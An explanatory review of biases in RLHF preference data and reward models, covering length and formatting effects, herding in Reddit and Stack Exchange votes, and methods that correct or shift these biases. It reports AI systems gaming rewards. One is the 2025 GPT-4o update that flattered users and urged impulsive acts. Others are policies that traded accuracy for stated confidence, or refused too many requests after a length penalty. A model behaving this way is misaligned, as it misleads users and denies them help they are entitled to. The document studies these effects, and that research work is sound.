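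Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets and checked how well the features predicted the votes. On average, the features' improvement over guessing was 67% as large as a reward model's and 84% as large as that of the full embeddings. The figure relative to the reward model was 93% for LMArena, a website where visitors vote on answers from competing language models, but only 30% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of votes on helpfulness and harmlessness. An earlier paper on the approach, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, had found that 5 to 10 concepts explained much of what embeddings could predict in six datasets.

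The reward models were far from perfect at predicting votes, averaging 0.766 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so these percentages do not mean that a few features explain most votes. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, because correctness may decide those votes and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. The results therefore describe what people reward when there is no single right answer.

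Some evidence suggests that the features reflect the raters' actual reasons. Some Community Alignment raters had explained their choices in writing, and the method did not use these explanations. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, an LLM judge found that the explanation matched at least one feature active in that pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The table shows some of the effects, in percentage points.

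| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Takes a definite side instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
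| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

A few preferences were similar across datasets, notably those for direct answers and for structured formatting over plain paragraphs. Most depended on the dataset, and some reversed. Reddit users, whose upvotes supplied the labels, favoured jokes and informality, while raters in HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked them. Reddit users also liked answers that took a critical stance and stressed negative consequences, which Community Alignment raters disliked. On LMArena, the strongest effect was against refusals, and in the clearest examples voters chose an answer that fulfilled a toxic request over one that declined it. HH-RLHF raters tended to do the reverse. Developers often combine such datasets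 to train one model, whose overall score then averages opposing preferences.

### When is length a merit?

Longer answers are often better, and this alone may explain a correlation between votes and length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a correction for length, acknowledges that people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides an answer's quality into "desirability", which covers qualities such as consistency and does not depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information, which usually grows with length. The longer warfarin answer, for instance, listed other painkillers and the warning signs of a bleed, both of which a user would have good reason to want.

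Even the experiment with a length-only reward gives this view some support. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, those answers won only 48% of comparisons, even though they were longer on average than those of the policy that won 56%. The researchers suggest that the drift penalty made the difference by discouraging repetitive padding, which is improbable under the starting model, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive. Without the penalty, the policy wrote even longer answers but won only 53%.

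*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also cites a finding by Bu and colleagues that two methods of weakening the link between reward and length made reward models less accurate overall, and more than doubled their errors on prompts where raters preferred the longer answer. "Accurate" here means agreeing with the raters, so the finding shows that length helps to predict votes but doesn't show whether the raters were right to prefer the longer answers.

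Experiments that change one thing at a time give better evidence than correlations, since a correlation in the data doesn't show that a trained model uses the feature. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives an example from a dataset for judging whether one sentence contradicts another. The word "never" is associated with contradiction there, but a model trained on the data may not rely on it. *UNMASK* tests this by making the smallest edit that removes a pattern and keeps the meaning, then checking whether the prediction changes. These tests confirmed nine of ten patterns in one model but only six in another trained on the same data.

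The two kinds of evidence on length can conflict. Fein and colleagues found a positive correlation of 0.27 between length and Skywork-Llama-8B's scores on the varied answers in RewardBench 2. But the same model was one of those that penalised wordiness in the maths problems, where correctness stayed the same. The longer answers in RewardBench 2 may have scored higher because their content was better.

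The same approach would work for the short warfarin answer. One edited version could repeat its warning in different ways, and another could use the same number of extra words to describe safer painkillers. A reward model is rewarding length if it raises the score equally for both versions, and information if it raises the score only for the second. This test doesn't show whether the added information deserves a higher score. People can compare the two versions, but they may also be impressed by padding or miss an error, so a pharmacist should check the medical claims.

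Reading the pairs can sometimes show whether a feature that predicts votes is also the reason for them. Raters in Community Alignment were less likely to choose answers that mentioned sustainability. Movva and colleagues read examples and found that the topic was usually irrelevant. When one user asked what to wear to a formal event, the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the environment. The raters probably disliked the digression rather than environmentalism, since about three quarters of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on their votes could still learn to penalise sustainability itself, including in answers to people who ask about it.

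The votes against refusals on LMArena probably have a different explanation. Many of these voters seem to have wanted the content that the other model supplied, and if so, their votes recorded their preferences correctly. Movva and colleagues overrode such votes by reversing the labels on up to 1,000 pairs. A developer who does this decides that some things voters want should not count in an answer's favour.

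## What do upvotes and thumbs-up measure?

LMArena's voters at least compare two answers side by side. A forum upvote comes from someone who came across a comment, could usually see how others had voted, and may not have read the alternatives. Developers are still tempted to use upvotes as preference labels because they are free, plentiful, and attached to questions that people really asked.

Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues built Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) from Reddit. It has 385,000 preference pairs, about four times as many as HH-RLHF by their count, and covers 18 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), from cooking to legal advice. Each pair includes a post with a question and two comments replying to it. A comment's score is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes.

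Earlier comments tend to have higher scores because more people have had a chance to see them. SHP therefore keeps a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was not posted first. Suppose one answer is posted at 9:00 and reaches 40 points, while another is posted at noon and reaches 60. SHP labels the noon answer as preferred because it scored higher despite having less time to collect votes. If the scores were reversed, the head start might explain the difference, so SHP would leave the pair out.

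Under this rule, the preferred comment is almost always the later one, so any sign in the text that a comment was written later predicts the label. For example, a remark about what the other replies have missed could increase a comment's reward whether or not it improves the answer.

Reward models can learn these labels fairly well. One with 3 billion parameters matched 72.8% of the held-out labels. The Stanford researchers also found that accuracy improved on most test pairs when they trained only on pairs in which one comment had at least twice the other's score. But they warn that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one. They also warn that Reddit's scores are public and influence later voters, and the timing rule does not correct for this influence.

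### One random vote

In 2013, Lev Muchnik and colleagues published a randomised experiment in which they gave some comments on a social news site an artificial upvote or downvote. According to the abstract, which the writer Gwern quotes in *LW anchoring experiment*, the upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Other users tended to correct the artificial downvotes. The site ordered comments by time, so an upvote didn't move a comment up the page. The increase must have come from people reacting to the vote itself, partly by changing their opinions and partly by voting more often.

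Reddit also uses scores to rank posts, so an early upvote can make a post more visible as well as more attractive. Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015), in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, tested the combined effect on 93,019 Reddit posts. Every two minutes, their program picked the newest post and randomly gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later they recorded the score, leaving out their own vote. On average, an upvote raised the final score by 11.02% and a downvote lowered it by 5.15%. The length of the delay made little difference.

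These averages combine very uneven effects. Most posts ended with 2 points or fewer, and the random upvote did not change the median score. But it made a post 7.9% more likely to reach 1,000 points and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. An 11% change would rarely reverse a preference pair in which one score is twice the other. Luck could matter more in popular threads, and much of SHP's data comes from these because its builders started from the 1,000 highest-scoring posts in each subreddit. However, Glenski and colleagues experimented on posts, while SHP compares comments.

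### Position, early votes and reputation

Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, puts the highest-scoring answers at the top by default. This makes it hard to tell whether people vote for an answer because they see its score or because they see it first. A good answer also attracts votes early and late, so early votes would predict later ones even if they didn't influence anyone.

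*Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) separates the effects of an answer's early votes and page position from the effect of its quality. It uses instrumental variables, a method common in economics that requires something that changes the suspected cause but is otherwise unconnected with the outcome. The researchers used timing, meaning how soon an answer arrived and how many answers came before it. Prompt answers collect more early votes and start higher on the page, and the researchers argue that timing reveals little about quality. They first predicted each answer's early votes and position from its timing, then estimated how these predicted values affected later votes. This should exclude differences in early votes that come from quality.

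The table compares their estimates with those of an ordinary regression. "Early" votes are the first 5% of votes on a question's answers, and larger numbers mean a stronger influence on later votes.

| Site | Early votes, ordinary regression | Early votes, instrumental variables | Position, ordinary regression | Position, instrumental variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
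| Math | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Super User | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

Ordinary regression made early votes look about twice as influential as they were. On two of the three sites it also understated the advantage of a high position.

To estimate how an author's reputation affects votes, Dev and colleagues used the popularity of the questions the author had answered, because an answer to a popular question can earn votes without being especially good. The author's reputation score had little effect. Gold badges, the rarest award on Stack Exchange, had an effect 1.6 to 2.2 times as large as the estimate from ordinary regression. A reward model given only the text can't learn to reward the badge, but it may learn to reward the writing style of people who have one.

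All of these estimates depend on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. For example, if experts tend to answer both sooner and better, timing is related to quality. The researchers tried to account for this by including the reputation each answerer had earned from answers. Whether timing can separate the effect of early votes from that of position is also debatable, since it affects both. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025) say in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* that it cannot.

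### Recovering quality from the order of votes

Liu, Wang and Lee try to estimate how people would have voted if an answer had appeared in a different position with different earlier votes. They model each vote as

$$P(\text{upvote}) = \text{sigmoid}\left(q + \lambda R + \nu L + \frac{\beta}{1+D}\right),$$

where $q$ is the answer's quality, $R$ summarises how positive the earlier votes were, $L$ is its length relative to other answers, and $D$ is its position, with 1 at the top. The method fits these quantities to the full sequence of votes. It then estimates quality by averaging the predicted votes over many possible positions and vote histories, while the answer stays the same.

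In one small example of the adjustment, two answers get three upvotes each, but one is always at the top and the other always second. The answer in second position scores slightly higher (0.486 against 0.466) because it got its votes from a worse position. In another example, two answers in the same position each get three upvotes and three downvotes. One gets all its upvotes first, while the other gets upvotes and downvotes in turn. The one with all its upvotes first scores lower (−0.146 against −0.118) because its later upvotes followed the majority and its downvotes went against it.

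Liu and colleagues tested the method on the 120 largest Stack Exchange communities. Nobody knows the true quality of the answers, so they used two substitutes: the sentiment of users' comments and helpfulness ratings from GPT-4o. In 74% to 78% of communities, depending on the measure, the adjusted ranking matched the substitute better than both the raw votes and an earlier model.

The match was still weak. On the politics site, the rank correlation with GPT-4o's ratings rose from 0.08 for raw votes to 0.26 after adjustment, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Comment writers can see the votes, and GPT-4o read their comments before rating the answers, so neither the comments nor the ratings are fully independent of the votes. The data also leave out everyone who read an answer without voting. The model can therefore estimate how position affects the choice between an upvote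 and a downvote, but not how many people never scrolled far enough to vote.

A more direct test is to ask people what they prefer without showing them any votes. Dev and colleagues describe a later study by Glenski and others that did this for 400 pairs of images, using an online game called GuessTheKarma. Reddit scores were poor predictors of which image people preferred.

### Whose taste is it?

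Even if voters were independent and had equal access to every answer, their preferences would differ between communities, much as they do between datasets. In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) used SHP's timing rule to build a dataset of about 1.4 million pairs from 187 subreddits. They trained one reward model with the subreddit's name and another without it. Including the name improved accuracy from 63.4% to 64.2% on politics and from 63.3% to 64.5% on gender and sexuality, but only from 66.1% to 66.2% on science.

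The subreddit's name made more difference when the researchers trained policies with DPO. GPT-4 judged which of two answers would get more upvotes in a given subreddit, and it picked the answer from the policy given the subreddit's name over the answer from a policy without it in 55% to 62% of cases. Answers that the policy wrote when given the name of a random subreddit from the same field won only 41% to 48% of comparisons with those it wrote when given the right name. Human judges preferred the policy with the right name in 46.5% of comparisons and the policy without a name in 37.1%, and the rest were ties.

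A community's taste is a real preference, unlike the extra votes a post gets for being at the top of the page. A developer who wants to please the members of one subreddit has good reason to train a model on their taste. But it is a problem if a general-purpose assistant is trained to treat that taste as a measure of quality.

### Training a language model on karma

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a reward model on Reddit votes and used it to train general-purpose language models. They hoped that karma, Reddit's name for net upvotes, would teach the models to "read the room", for instance by recognising when a joke is appropriate. They collected about 400,000 comments on 80,000 posts from 14,000 communities. A comment counted as good if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it replied to, a threshold meant to adjust for community size.

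The 40% rule has some odd results. A reply to a comment with 1,000 points needs 400 points to count as good, but a reply to a comment with 2 points needs only 0.8, so it passes with the 1 point it has before anyone votes. Unlike SHP, the rule also doesn't account for when a comment was posted.

The 1-billion-parameter reward model took the post, the surrounding comments and the reply as input, and estimated the probability that the reply was good. It was right for 70.8% of held-out comments. Scott and Roberts then used it to train six language models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, training each once on ordinary chat prompts and once on Reddit conversations.

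All six models improved slightly on a humour test, whichever prompts they trained on, but the best score was only 0.535, up from 0.512. After training on ordinary chat, five of the six also produced less toxic text. After training on Reddit conversations, three became more toxic and three less. The table shows the results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Scores closer to zero are better.

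| Language model | Before training | Trained on ordinary chat | Trained on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon-7B | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| LLaMA-8B | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia-70M | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia-1B | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

Truthfulness fell in all six models trained on ordinary chat, even though this training included no Reddit text. Scott and Roberts conclude that the reward itself works against accuracy. They also considered whether the models had forgotten facts, but scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by no more than 0.01 in this setting.

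The experiment doesn't establish this conclusion, though it is plausible. According to the abstract, factuality fell in every condition, but the three Pythia models became more truthful by this measure when trained on Reddit conversations. The study also didn't compare its reward model with one trained on other data, so any imperfect reward might have had a similar effect. The reward model learned only from Reddit comments, and the language models may have exploited its mistakes on unfamiliar chat answers.

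Scott and Roberts also trained a second reward model that saw the subreddit's name and the time of posting. It predicted karma better, scoring a good comment above a bad one 77.2% of the time, up from 75.0%. But Falcon-1B did worse when trained with it than with the first reward model and, except on stereotyping, worse than before training. Toxicity was 0.100, compared with 0.041 under the first reward model and 0.058 before training, and sycophancy was 0.593, compared with 0.383 and 0.482. Pythia-1B, the only other model they tried, did worse on humour and stereotyping but better on toxicity and sycophancy.

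This is probably because the subreddit and the time of posting help to predict votes but don't indicate how well a reply is written. A reward model that relies on them can predict votes while learning less from the text. This doesn't contradict the results of Kumar and colleagues, whose policies were also given the subreddit's name and had to write answers that its members would upvote. An ordinary chat has no subreddit, so this information was of no use to the policy in *KARMA*.

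### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They do not see how others voted, so these votes should be free of herding. However, the voter is also the person the answer is meant to please, and Shapira and colleagues expected sycophancy to be worst in this situation.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

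The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to OpenAI's existing training rewards. It also changed other things, including memory and the freshness of the data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

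A made-up example shows how an extra reward can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while a reward based on users' thumbs ratings scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the thumbs reward gets 20% of the weight, the honest answer leads by $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$. At 30%, it trails by 0.2. The primary reward still scores the honest answer 1 point higher, but training now pushes the policy towards flattery.

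OpenAI's tests before the release did not prevent it:

- **Automated tests** generally looked good, but none of those that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that they liked the new model. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage.
- **Expert testers** had a sense that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not specifically report sycophancy.

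OpenAI weighed the positive numbers against the testers' unease and released the model, a decision it later called wrong. The trial was not an independent check, because it relied partly on the same kind of votes as the new reward. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a more flattering model does better in both training and the trial. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers are good.

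The episode is strong evidence that user approval can rise while a model gets worse in ways its developer cares about, but weaker evidence about how much of the change came from the thumbs ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its account doesn't include the reward weights or results from training without the new reward.

### Splitting the vote

One problem with a thumbs-up is that it can mean either "this is a good answer" or "I agree with this". On the discussion forum LessWrong, readers vote on a comment's quality, which gives it karma, and vote separately on whether they agree with it, so they can reward a well-argued comment that they think is wrong. A dataset built from such votes would have two aspect scores, and a developer would not have to guess whether a vote was for quality or agreement.

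Separate votes may still be influenced by earlier votes. In *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, the forum user TurnTrout points out that readers see the author's name, the karma and the agreement score before the comment's text. TurnTrout worries that this anchors their judgement, and proposes hiding both scores for the first hour or moving them below the comment.

There is little direct evidence of anchoring on LessWrong. In 2012, Gwern and other authors flipped a coin after publishing a post and used a second account to leave a comment beginning "Upvoted" or "Downvoted", followed by a stock reason, without casting the vote. After a month, the eight posts with a positive comment averaged 44 points and the nine with a negative one averaged 21. Without one very popular post, the averages were 33 and 21. Chance could easily produce such a difference with so few posts. The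 experiment also tested the effect of a comment when LessWrong had a single karma score, so it can't show whether visible agreement scores influence readers now.

Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, replied to TurnTrout that readers need karma to decide what to read, since they skip most of what they scroll past. The site does put the scores at the bottom in its main feed, where it shortens comments so that the bottom is easy to see. Elsewhere, the team prefers to keep karma and agreement next to each other so that users understand the two are different. TurnTrout came to favour a compromise, with karma at the top, to help readers choose what to read, and agreement at the bottom.

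Another user suggested letting people vote only if they had not seen the scores, or giving their votes a different weight if they had. A developer would get fewer labels, but they would be closer to independent judgements. Readers would lose the scores as a guide to what is worth reading.

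## Can a known bias be subtracted from a single score?

If a developer knows that a reward model scores answers higher for being longer, they can try to remove the effect of length and keep the single score. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this, and most reduce the bias they target, at least on the tests their inventors chose. Showing that the trained language model improves is harder, because a model that can no longer gain reward by writing more may exaggerate another trait that raises its score.

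### Comparing answers at equal length

The mildest correction leaves the reward alone and adjusts the evaluation. AlpacaEval is a test in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. Its length-controlled version fits a logistic regression to the verdicts, which in simplified form is

$$P(\text{judge prefers the model}) = \text{sigmoid}(q + b\,\Delta),$$

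where $\Delta$ is the difference in length, $b$ is the judge's taste for longer answers and $q$ stands for everything else about the model. Setting $\Delta$ to zero estimates how often the model would have won if both answers had been equally long. If $q$ is 0.2 and length adds 0.6 in a typical pair, the model wins 69% of ordinary comparisons but only 55% at equal length. LMArena's style control does the same for human votes. It adds differences in length, headings, lists and bold type to the Bradley-Terry model, and this changes the ranking of language models considerably.

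The regression only partly controls for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a test in which researchers told one model to write answers of different lengths, and its length-controlled win rate still varied between 23% and 29%. The regression also doesn't separate padding from information. If a model's answers are longer because they contain more information, some of the effect of that information is included in $b$ and is removed when $\Delta$ is set to zero.

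### Taking length out of the reward

The developer has to correct the reward itself to change what a policy learns. A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token or character. A common choice is 0.001 points per character, so 1,000 extra characters lower the reward by one point. Reward models use different scales, so the same penalty may be trivial for one and overwhelming for another.

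Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the length bonus from the reward model's own scores. They assume that each score is the sum of true quality and a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus as the average score of answers of similar length, then subtract it. Suppose answers of about 100 words average 1.0 and answers of about 300 words average 2.0. A 100-word answer that scored 1.4 is corrected to 0.4, and a 300-word answer that scored 2.1 is corrected to 0.1, so the short answer ranks higher. In practice, they fit a smooth curve through the scores instead of using simple averages.

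The method needs no new labels or training, and it corrects the scores of 300,000 answers in 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, it raised accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, by 3.11 points on average, compared with 2.18 for the fixed penalty. Models with a strong length bias gained most. But the method assumes that true quality does not depend on length. If longer answers are better on average, the curve includes that difference and the correction removes it too.

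ODIN (Chen and others, 2024) separates length from quality during training. The reward model has two output layers, or heads, and adds their scores to predict the rater's choice. Extra loss terms push one head to follow length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the other. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, ODIN's policies scored better than ordinary ones at the same answer length. But when Bu and colleagues reimplemented ODIN, its policy won 28% of comparisons with an uncorrected policy and lost 31%. They compared the two policies at the same stage of training instead of at equal length, so this does not directly contradict the original result.

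Bu and colleagues also tried keeping the length head and learning how much weight to give it for each prompt. The policy trained this way won 37% of comparisons with the uncorrected one and lost 28%, with shorter answers on average (228 tokens against 261). A correction that varies with the prompt may have done better because a request for a detailed explanation needs a longer answer than a yes-or-no question.

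### Corrections inside the reward model

A developer can also look for the bias in the reward model's activations, the lists of numbers that it computes on the way to a score. Fein and colleagues took the final activations for wordy and concise versions of the same correct answers and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction $p$, which they scaled to length 1. They then removed the part of each new activation $h$ that lies along it:

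$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

The correction narrowed the gap between wordy and concise answers on the maths problems, both in the older model that liked length and in the newer ones that penalised it. It also worked for hedging. Afterwards, every reward model preferred the direct answer on questions it had ranked correctly without hedges, and the hedged answer on questions it had got wrong. The method did not work well for sycophancy or the preference for particular models' writing styles, perhaps because no single direction represents either bias.

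In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) find the neurons whose activity most closely follows five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type and words repeated from the prompt. They fix each of these neurons at its median value, so that it contributes the same amount to every answer's score. This changes less than 2% of the neurons.

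Shinoda and colleagues used RM-Bench to compare their method with a length penalty and with calibration. RM-Bench contains correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the easy pairs, while the incorrect answer has it in the hard pairs. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on both.

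| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Same style | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2B) | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| | Length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| | Calibration | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| | Neurons at median | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| FsfairX (7B) | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| | Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
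| | Calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| | Neurons at median | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

After calibration, style had almost no effect on GRM's scores, but FsfairX's scores strongly favored plain answers. This barely shows in the averages because the gains on hard pairs offset the losses on easy ones. Fixing the neurons avoided the losses but left most of the bias. No correction changed accuracy on same-style pairs by more than 1.6 points, so removing a bias did little to improve how well the reward models judged content.

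The same disagreement about length appears in trained policies. When Shinoda and colleagues used GRM to label data for training Llama-3-8B, adding a length penalty raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.5% to 44.5% but lowered the ordinary win rate from 47.5% to 40.2%. Fixing the neurons raised the length-controlled rate to 41.9% and the ordinary rate to 50.1%.

### Correcting the data

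If the bias comes from the preference pairs, a developer can instead change the pairs, for example by selecting them so that the longer answer wins no more often than the shorter one. When Singhal and colleagues did this with WebGPT, the strong correlation between reward and length turned slightly negative (−0.13), but accuracy on held-out votes fell by 8.9 points to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed.

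Adding training pairs avoids discarding data. Kim and others generate some pairs with similar content but different lengths, and others with similar lengths but different content. RRM adds pairs that include answers borrowed from unrelated prompts. It labels an answer to the actual question as better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed answers as tied, however polished they look. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that RRM raised a policy's length-controlled win rate from 33.5% to 52.5% while shortening its answers. The result comes from one language model and has no error bars.

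Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, explain why more data of the same kind does not help. A spurious feature can predict the winner directly, or it can accompany a real merit and take some of the credit. Both patterns belong to the source of the data, so they remain however many pairs a developer collects. Training on ties breaks them. A tie consists of two equally good answers that differ in the spurious feature, with a coin toss deciding which one the label calls better. If $m$ is the gap between their scores, the average loss is

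$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \text{sigmoid}(m) + \log \text{sigmoid}(-m)\big].$$

The loss on a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Training therefore moves the scores closer together, with a strength that depends on $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the gap between them. This is zero when the gap is zero, so ties that the model already scores equally have no effect on training. Moya and colleagues pick the ties with the largest gaps, which they can find by scoring the candidates once. They prove, under simplifying assumptions about how ties vary, that this is the best choice on average when only the gaps are known.

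In one experiment, a small Llama model learned to recommend hotels. Seven irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, were associated with better hotels in the training data and with worse ones in the test data. The model chose correctly 92.1% of the time with 500 selected ties, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ties. In a second task, which used emojis as the irrelevant feature, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. The researchers could make reliable ties because they had added the irrelevant features themselves. A tie for length would need extra words that make the answer neither better nor worse, and Moya and colleagues leave open how to make such ties from natural data.

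Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, keep the original training pairs but change their weights. They estimate how each pair affects a reward model's errors on the easy and hard parts of RM-Bench, calculate which weights would raise accuracy on the hard part while lowering it on the easy part, and retrain the model with those weights. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the hard pairs and fell by 14.0 on the easy ones. RM-Bench was used both to choose the weights and to measure the result, so the gain on hard pairs is weaker evidence than a gain on an unrelated test would be.

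The reweighting also lowered accuracy by 44.1 points on the easy pairs for RM-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but deserve an answer. Wang and colleagues traced the drop to training pairs that preferred a long, helpful answer to a short refusal. Reducing the influence of these pairs weakened the preference for helping as well as the preference for length. Setting separate targets for each type of question raised the overall RM-Bench score by 1.7 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3.

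### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of effect reward bias substitution. A correction weakens one bias, and optimisation then changes another feature without improving the answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, they produced an example with ordinary tools. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens, with four training runs at each setting.

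| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free-form) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

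On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the model trained with the largest penalty gave far fewer correct answers and stated slightly more confidence in its answers. Training without the penalty caused neither change, so the penalty is responsible. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success.

Lamparth and colleagues think that the policy moved from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. Hedges take up tokens, so the penalty discourages them, and reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower. This is plausible, but they did not test whether the reward model rewarded the higher stated confidence. The rise in confidence is also small compared with the fall in accuracy, and a strong penalty might have reduced accuracy in some other way. The four runs with the largest penalty varied considerably, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to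 0.52 for TriviaQA accuracy, and the experiment used only one policy and one reward model. The results are good evidence that a successful length correction can do hidden damage, but how it does so is less certain.

An earlier result suggests the side effect can take other forms. When Miao and others re-examined a length penalty on three language models with a different reward model, quality still declined late in training. The remaining fault was that the policies were too cautious and refused too many requests. Miao and others showed this with examples but did not compare refusals with those of an unpenalised policy.

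Sycophancy is another candidate because it is connected with length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts whose writers had asked whether they were in the wrong and had been judged at fault by the forum's users. Answers that endorsed the writer's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after allowing for differences between models and posts. A developer who rewards brevity might therefore favour endorsement by accident. However, the researchers found no reliable link with length when they measured sycophancy by whether a model cleared the writer in a separate yes-or-no verdict. Beigi and others found the opposite association, as training a policy to exploit a reward model's bias toward long answers also made the policy more sycophantic. In the length-penalty experiment, sycophancy did not change significantly. The connection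 seems real, but its direction depends on the setting.

### Why a fixed set of answers cannot settle it

Most tests of reward models use a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test is guaranteed to show whether a bias was removed or just moved, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer.

In the proof, each answer has three features, which can be thought of as length, confidence and quality. Only quality matters, but a flawed reward model adds up all three. The correction subtracts length. In the test set, the three features are unrelated. A developer applies the same reward model and correction to four different starting models. Every possible test score is identical in the four cases, because the test set, reward model and correction are the same. The starting models differ only in which features are related in their own answers.

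Training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model makes some of that model's answers more likely and others less likely. Rewarding length therefore also promotes whatever accompanies length in those answers, and subtracting the length bias from the score removes this effect. If the penalty's strength $\beta$ is 1, the subtraction changes average quality by minus the correlation between length and quality, and average confidence by minus the correlation between length and confidence.

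| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The definition of substitution is broader than the name suggests because it counts any change in another spurious feature, including a decrease, such as the fall in confidence in the proof's example. If confident answers were shorter instead of longer, the correction would raise confidence, as in the TriviaQA experiment, and the proof would still hold.

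The theorem applies when the test answers come from a source other than the starting model, as in standard benchmarks. If the answers come from the starting model, a developer who knows $\beta$ can weight each one by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the trained policy will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives.

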